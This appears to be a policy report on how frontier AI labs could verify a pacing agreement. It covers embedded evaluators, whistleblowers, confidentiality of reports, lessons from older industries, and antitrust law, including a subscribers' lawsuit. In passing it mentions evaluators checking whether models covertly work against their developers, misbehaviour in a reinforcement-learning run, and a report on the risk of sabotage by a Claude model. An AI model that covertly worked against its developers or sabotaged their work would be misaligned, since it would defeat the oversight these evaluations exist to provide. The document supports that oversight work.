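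*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several independent methods to check compliance. It describes six, for rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through interviews and whistleblower programmes. If three independent methods each had a 10% chance per quarter of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27%. But according to the paper, many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

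Training is also hard to tell from ordinary use. The classic sign of a large training run is heavy, regular traffic between thousands of chips. But in reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when they serve customers. A monitoring device that measures only traffic or power use could misclassify training as ordinary use, or the reverse, but someone inside the company could look at what the machines were running.

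### Embedded evaluators

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. He wants them to check whether a lab follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. The table lists the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI named between September and November 2026.

| Lab | Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
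|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs approval |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model tests and behaviour | Still limited | Still limited |
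| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and versions of the model from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and documents for six weeks | Nothing on models used only internally |
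| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's staff |

The details about Anthropic come mainly from a company post of 15 October, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Amodei confirmed in November that the work had begun. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to source code, training data and monitoring systems "based on what each evaluation needs".

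At Anthropic, METR's team has company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will try to share details when there is a strong reason. Not knowing the design makes it only slightly harder to check a waiting period, but much harder to measure algorithmic progress.

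Neither company reached these terms easily. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The terms are still better than those evaluators used to get. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which of evaluators' findings went into its own safety reports. By the spring of 2026, METR had pilot agreements with several companies that gave the companies no right to approve its industry-wide report, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

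OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, that the pilots are short, and that OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For a rival, this is the most serious gap, because it is the one thing a pacing agreement would need an evaluator to check. METR's role at Anthropic comes closer, since METR can report on the company's practices.

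### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them

An evaluator may find a breach and still not report it. If it notices 30% of breaches each quarter but reports only half of them, q, the quarterly chance that a breach is reported, falls to 0.15. That is just below what the labs need to sustain the agreement when the race has a 20% chance of ending.

Money is one possible reason for an evaluator to keep quiet. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so it does not need the labs' money to survive. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in older industries. More evaluators could then afford to do the job, but each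 would risk losing a customer by speaking up.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Faculty is hard to reconcile with these requirements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's owner, Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also delicate, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

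An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still needs the lab's permission to come back. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's July incident, they spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The investigators stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders had influenced their decisions about drafting and redacting the report.

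Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own terms support part of the criticism, since they allow OpenAI to withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property.

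METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a lab and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any evaluator. A lab that planned to cheat would have been less likely to choose a known critic, so the choice should slightly raise rivals' confidence in Anthropic.

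### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so regulators send examiners to inspect its records directly.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot choose its examiners, refuse them documents or end their visit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, sets the fees it charges them. Its examiners can also demand changes, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

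There are usually more of them, too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will struggle to keep up with the documents a lab produces. METR has about one person at Anthropic for every 930 employees. Six people could still monitor a narrow rule, such as a waiting period, if they did not also have to study every other risk.

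Even in banking, supervisors' access and legal powers are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. A pacing agreement should therefore specify what happens after an evaluator reports a breach, and by when.

Banks also differ from labs in who needs the information. Examiners report to a regulator, and their findings usually stay secret from other banks. If a lab is holding back because its rivals are doing the same, it needs to know whether they still are.

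### Telling rivals without passing on secrets

An evaluator that works with several labs has to reassure each one without revealing what the others are building. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know which lab made it, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR also trains new staff by asking them awkward questions in mock conversations. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the METR team embedded there.

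These measures limit leaks, but an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is a tempting target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for accessing public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The safest report contains only what the agreement requires. For a 14-day waiting period, the procedure could work like this:

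1. The labs agree on one question, such as whether anyone used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days, and on the exact wording of the possible answers.
2. When training ends, the lab creates a *hash* of the final model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It sends the code to the evaluator, who records the date.
3. The evaluator compares the code with the model on the lab's systems and searches the logs for forbidden uses.
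4. At the end of each quarter, the evaluator publishes one of the agreed answers, and states whether the lab refused it any access.

The fixed date also protects secrets. If the evaluator reported only after a training run, rivals would learn from every report that a new model existed. METR similarly warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because the listener could work out the rest.

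Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if rivals may choose the questions. Suppose a lab's new model could score anywhere within a 14-point range on Epoch AI's index, which is equal to a year's progress. A rival could narrow that range to less than half a point by asking five times whether the model scores above a certain number, halving the range each time. The parties should therefore agree on one threshold in advance and not allow questions about any other.

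When a lab redacts a report, someone also needs to check the redactions. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and published its opinion of Anthropic's reasons for each kind of redaction. Rivals can learn from such a review whether a lab is hiding something important, without learning what it is.

One clean report may not be enough for one lab to trust another. Suppose lab A puts the probability that lab B is careful at 0.4, and the evaluator would catch a fast lab 30% of the time. A clean report raises A's estimate to 0.49, still below a threshold of 0.5. A second clean report raises it to 0.58. A short first pause may therefore end before A has reason to trust B.

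### What employees can add

Employees know about the activities that are hardest to see from outside, such as internal use of models and small experiments. If 20 people know that their lab is cheating and each has a 1% chance per quarter of reporting it, there is an 18% chance each quarter that at least one of them will. That alone would be just enough to support the deal with a 20% chance of the race ending. If only five people know, the chance of a report falls to 5%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but fear of dismissal can silence everyone at once.

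In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, rivals will probably hear less from OpenAI's staff now.

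The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to cancel their stock options.

Evaluators' contracts can also limit how they use what a lab's employees tell them. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which hints at the information without revealing it. METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff.

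California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but a broken promise to a rival may be neither. The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. To make a promise more credible to rivals, a lab could write it into this framework. That would also give employees a clearer right to report a breach.

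### How AI companies have kept voluntary pledges

Sixteen companies made a set of eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored how well the companies had kept them, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For the commitment to protect *model weights*, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

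A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, since it may have protected its weights well and published nothing about it. But a rival has the same evidence as Wang and colleagues, so a company that keeps its promise without disclosing it does little to reassure the rival.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, 12 had published one by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these 12 frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria taken from other dangerous industries. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified a capability level at which development would pause.

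The criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so the low scores partly reflect how little the companies had agreed to. The clearest commitment was to publish a document by a set date, and most signatories did so, though not always on time. They did much less where the wording let them set their own standard.

### Evidence from older industries

After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the US chemical industry tried to show that it could control its own risks. Its trade association required members to join a programme called Responsible Care, with codes on pollution and safety. In its early years, members reported on their own progress, with no outside checks and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and found that members cut their pollution more slowly.

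Members might have differed from other companies in ways unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by comparing similar plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. One explanation is that poor performers joined for the reputation. The association later required outside certification.

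US nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experts from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives hear them at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

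Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the operators' belief that one more accident could ruin them all. He showed how much INPO depended on the government regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives left.

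Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Nuclear operators had little to hide from one another because most sold electricity in separate regions. AI labs compete for the same customers and could not let a rival's engineers inspect their models, so they would need independent inspectors.

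Price-fixing cartels are closer to the labs' situation in that their members are competitors and each gains by cheating. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies of them in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year and others survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed were bigger problems.

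*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), by the same economists, covers 81 international cartels. Cartels were less likely to break up if they had agreed in advance how to compensate members when demand changed, and more likely to if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may have been a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, but the result is a reason to be wary of the formula for q, which relies on permanent punishment. Members' discount rates also affected whether cartels broke up, which fits the formula better. A company in financial difficulty, for example, cares more about this quarter's sales. The sample contains only cartels that the authorities caught, so the most secretive ones may behave differently.

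INPO had outside inspections and penalties set in advance, and its members complied better than those of early Responsible Care, which had neither. The cartels that lasted longer had a plan for changing circumstances. Labs could adopt all three measures, but they would need a government's help to make their penalties as strong as the nuclear regulator made INPO's.

### How a breakdown begins

An AI agreement may start to fail well before anyone openly breaks it, and the first sign is often a change in what a promise means. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy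 in October 2024 and that the current version defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main list of changes on its website omitted the removal of the original promise, but a marked-up document linked from the page showed it.

Broken promises about resources can be even harder to detect. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to safety work, but Jan Leike, formerly one of its leading safety researchers, later claimed that it had not kept the promise. Altman reaffirmed the pledge in 2024. Without published figures, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

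Labs may also start to publish reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later, a delay that led 60 British parliamentarians to accuse it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. xAI published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline.

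With embedded evaluators, the earliest sign that a lab is breaking an agreement might be a small reduction in their access. For example, the lab might close a folder they could read the month before or move a project to a team they do not meet. Such changes can have innocent reasons, so an agreement could require labs to announce and explain any reduction in access beforehand. An unannounced reduction would then count as a breach, even if the evaluators never learned what the folder contained.

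## Keeping the talks within competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, forbids many agreements between competitors, and a good motive is not always a defence. The written terms and regular reports that let labs check compliance with an agreement can also help prove in court that the agreement exists.

### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A lab that slows down alone does not break this rule, because a violation requires an agreement between at least two parties.

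An agreement does not have to be in writing, but similar behaviour alone does not prove one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had all stayed out, but each could have had its own reasons. The Supreme Court ruled that the case could not go ahead without facts that made an agreement plausible. Such facts can include private contacts between the companies, or conduct that would have hurt each of them unless the others did the same.

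The labs' leaders have said they would lose business if they slowed down alone, so a court might suspect an agreement if several slowed down at once. Each lab could answer that it was responding to the same alarming incident.

Companies can also accept an invitation by acting on it. In 1934 a Texas cinema chain sent a letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received it. The distributors largely complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy even though there was no direct proof that the distributors had spoken to each other. Labs can trust a public proposal more easily when it is common knowledge among them, but that common knowledge can also be evidence against them.

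Once a plaintiff has proved that an agreement exists, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, so the court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefit.

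### Why a safety defence is difficult

Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is such an agreement, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. The labs could reply that they would still sell as much use of their existing models as customers wanted, and that only improvement would slow. But customers also benefit when companies compete to improve their products, so the labs might only persuade a court to apply the rule of reason rather than treat the pause as illegal per se.

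The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it does not stop anyone from racing.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is an obstacle to a safety defence, even under the rule of reason. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", and added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

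A lab would therefore have to show that the agreement improved competition, for example because joint tests let buyers compare the safety of models, which they cannot judge themselves. Proving that competition makes AI dangerous would help it little. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But an unsafe bridge can also kill people who did not pay for it, so the labs would have to rely on the scale of the danger.

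A dispute over car pollution shows what the Court's strict rule can prevent. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies shared patents without charge, which looked like cooperation for the public good, but the government said they also agreed on when to introduce each device.

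The carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved devices from four outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 cars. The carmakers then equipped their 1966 models. They settled the case in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

A pacing agreement would differ from the carmakers' case by restricting capabilities instead of safeguards. However, labs that agree on a common safety standard may lose interest in exceeding it, as the carmakers allegedly did. An agreement is easier to defend, and probably safer, if each lab remains free to introduce better safeguards before its rivals do.

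### Which kinds of dealing are riskiest

The table runs from lowest to highest legal risk. The ranking is approximate because American courts have barely begun to consider safety agreements between AI labs.

| Form of dealing | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| One lab admits evaluators | Very low | Agreeing the decision with rivals first |
| Sharing information about threats | Low | Including prices, release dates or training plans |
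| Shared tests | Low to moderate | Showing rivals the capability scores of unreleased models |
| Common standards | Moderate | Shutting out smaller firms, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
| Matched public pledges | Moderate to high | Making an offer to named rivals, or discussing terms privately |
| Separate contracts with an auditor that can order a pause | High | Making each contract depend on rivals signing |
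| A direct agreement on pace | Very high | Penalties for going faster |

Threat information is near the top because the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a 2014 joint statement that properly designed exchanges of similar information, about cyber threats, were unlikely to raise concerns. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the statement covered technical details such as the signs of an attack, not prices, output or strategic plans. A jailbreak fits this description well, unlike the date of a rival's next training run.

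Standards are riskier because companies can use them to exclude competitors. In 1980 the makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said plastic was dangerous, but the largest of them lost the resulting antitrust case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, in the Supreme Court in 1988. An AI standards body would face a similar risk if the leading labs could outvote everyone else.

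An auditor can make a joint pause somewhat easier to defend, but Felstead points out that one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. Separate contracts may not avoid the problem either. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to cheaper warehouse clubs, and the makers agreed on condition that their competitors did the same. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was an agreement between the makers. An assurance contract that binds no lab until its rivals have signed includes the same kind of condition, which makes signing safe for a lab but can also help to prove that it made a deal with its competitors.

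### Routes to legal protection

Labs have several ways to reduce these risks, but those that protect them best require the most help from the government.

| Route | Whose approval the labs need | Protection against private lawsuits | Could it cover an agreed pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint petitioning | Nobody's | Strong, but only for the request | No, labs can only ask for it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody's, but they must notify both agencies to limit damages | Partial | No |
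| Business review letter | The Justice Department's | None | In theory |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president's or a delegate's, and the attorney general's | A defence for acts within the agreement | Yes |
| New law | Congress's | As much as Congress chooses | Yes |

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would harm their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for restrictions on lorries. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore write a bill together that limited the pace of AI, but they could not agree to follow its terms before Congress passed it.

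Labs also could not jointly stop work to put pressure on Congress. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that their boycott was illegal per se. An agreement among labs to pause until Congress acted could look much the same.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, including experiments and the testing of prototypes. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify both federal antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount. Since 2004 the act has also protected standards bodies that are open and balanced and allow appeals, but not the companies that take part in them. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety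 Collaborations* that the act excludes agreements to restrict output. It could therefore cover a shared testing laboratory, but not a rule that every lab must pause when one model fails.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan the company has described. A quick reply is possible, since the antitrust agencies aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days during the pandemic. But a favourable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and the department can later change its position. Its antitrust division may also have a new head soon, as the president nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

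Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president or a delegate bring companies together to agree on how to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep a record of them. A company that acts within the resulting agreement has a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. In August 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

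This is the only existing route in the table that could cover a pacing agreement and also protect the labs from lawsuits by their customers. But it depends on the president, who opposes slowing down. The government might be more willing to use it for narrower work, such as protecting model weights from theft.

Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the research act to allow temporary limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk and are open to review. Or Congress could copy the exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. It could also require labs to stop at certain capability thresholds. A lab that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring, and Meta would have to stop too.

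Labs also have less official guidance than they once did. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors. These described some collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge, such as joint research that faced at least three comparable independent competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date.

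In the first half of 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and Felstead reports that several responses asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November.

### European law

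A pacing agreement that affected European customers would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development", so labs could hardly argue that slowing research falls outside it. It also covers coordination that falls short of an agreement. Companies can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

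Article 101(3) allows an otherwise illegal agreement if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It leaves enough competition in the market.

The companies have to prove all four, and usually have to judge for themselves in advance whether they can.

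The European Commission applied these conditions generously in 1999, when it allowed the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing the least efficient models. Some machines would become more expensive, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. A European court might therefore give labs more credit for protecting the public than an American one would.

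Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only if the customers harmed by an agreement are largely among the people who benefit. If a pause made an AI subscription worth €1 a month less, it would have to give each subscriber safety benefits worth at least €12 a year. If a disaster would cost a subscriber €100,000, the pause would have to lower the yearly chance of one by at least 0.012 percentage points. Nobody can yet measure the risk precisely enough to prove a reduction that small.

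The labs would also have to show that less restrictive steps, such as using outside evaluators, would not be enough. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want three times their losses and an order ending the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent subscribers nationwide.

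Most of the evidence is public. The complaint cites Amodei's September essay and the same-day replies in which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint also uses the companies' statements about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

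The complaint also describes private contacts. It alleges that company representatives had met regularly as a working group since July, and cites OpenAI's confirmation that it had worked with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. In Levine's account, those contacts do not clearly involve SpaceXAI, so the case against the company seems to rest mainly on Musk's public support for Amodei.

A lab that agrees with an essay has not necessarily agreed to do what it proposes. The first step was for each lab to admit evaluators, and Holland & Knight point out that this does not require competitors to coordinate. Amodei also presented limits on pace as a later step that might need a waiver, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed to them. The plaintiffs could probably best respond by pointing to the working group, if they can find out what it discussed.

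Recent rulings do not clearly favour either side. Legal 500 describes two similar cases about hotels that used the same pricing software. An appeals court in the eastern US let one proceed in July 2026, partly because the hotels had allegedly exchanged private data. The appeals court that covers California had rejected the other in 2025, though the allegations were not identical. If labs exchanged unpublished training plans, the subscribers' case would be more like the one that was allowed to proceed.

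The subscribers must also show that they lost something. They claim that they will receive less improvement for the same price, but accept that any slowdown has yet to affect the products on sale. This could be a serious weakness, because a judge in the same district recently dismissed a comparable claim against Google. Consumers had argued that Google's search agreements held back innovation, but offered no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available.

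If the subscribers did prove a loss, the damages could be large. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a court decides that the slowdown made each subscription worth 5% less. Their losses would be $120 million a year, or $360 million once the damages are tripled. A plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one of the conspirators, and that company cannot make the others contribute. A lab considering a pact therefore risks having to pay for losses on its partners' sales as well as its own.

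SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That decision does not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

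### What officials have said

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has been the most hostile to an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, according to Mondaq, meaning that the leading companies might be trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also questioned their sincerity. But he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to new guidance than to an exemption.

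Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work. He said anyone at a frontier lab who had a concern "would get a meeting", and mentioned the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a possible model. Bloomberg reported that the department was considering guidance on AI safety.

Two officials from the previous administration also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and the law already permits legitimate safety collaboration.

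These statements help with warnings and tests much more than with pacing. None of the four said that labs may agree to slow down. A lab could take up Woodward's offer and ask about a shared list of jailbreaks, but it would be reckless to treat the offer as permission for a joint pause.

### Is pacing a cartel?

The subscribers argue that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. On this view, a pacing agreement is an ordinary cartel, despite its unusual justification. If no lab has to hurry, each can spend less on training and keep charging the same price. Amodei's remark that coordination would let companies slow down without losing commercial advantage sounds reasonable to a safety researcher, but a plaintiff's lawyer would read it as a description of how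 cartel members benefit.

A successful cartel also needs customers who cannot easily go elsewhere. If Meta and the Chinese developers kept improving their models, they would take customers from labs that had slowed down. The cartel charge would be more serious if an agreement covered every strong developer, or if its members also tried to restrict outsiders. Unfortunately, pacing would also work best under these conditions.

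Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture concerns laws as well as private deals. A rule that requires $20 million of testing a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a lab that earns $40 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. This protects start-ups more than it protects a company just above the limit.

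The labs' main reply is that they have asked for government involvement, not secret deals. Amodei proposed that the government mediate the talks or at least permit them. Altman welcomed a federal framework with the same safety requirements for everyone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

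The scope of the exemption the companies want is less clear. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies could respond to the suspicion of moat-digging by publishing the text they want. A waiver that covered release dates could help a cartel far more than one limited to incidents and test methods.

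Many specialists think labs do not need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts, and most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or quick answers from the agencies. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

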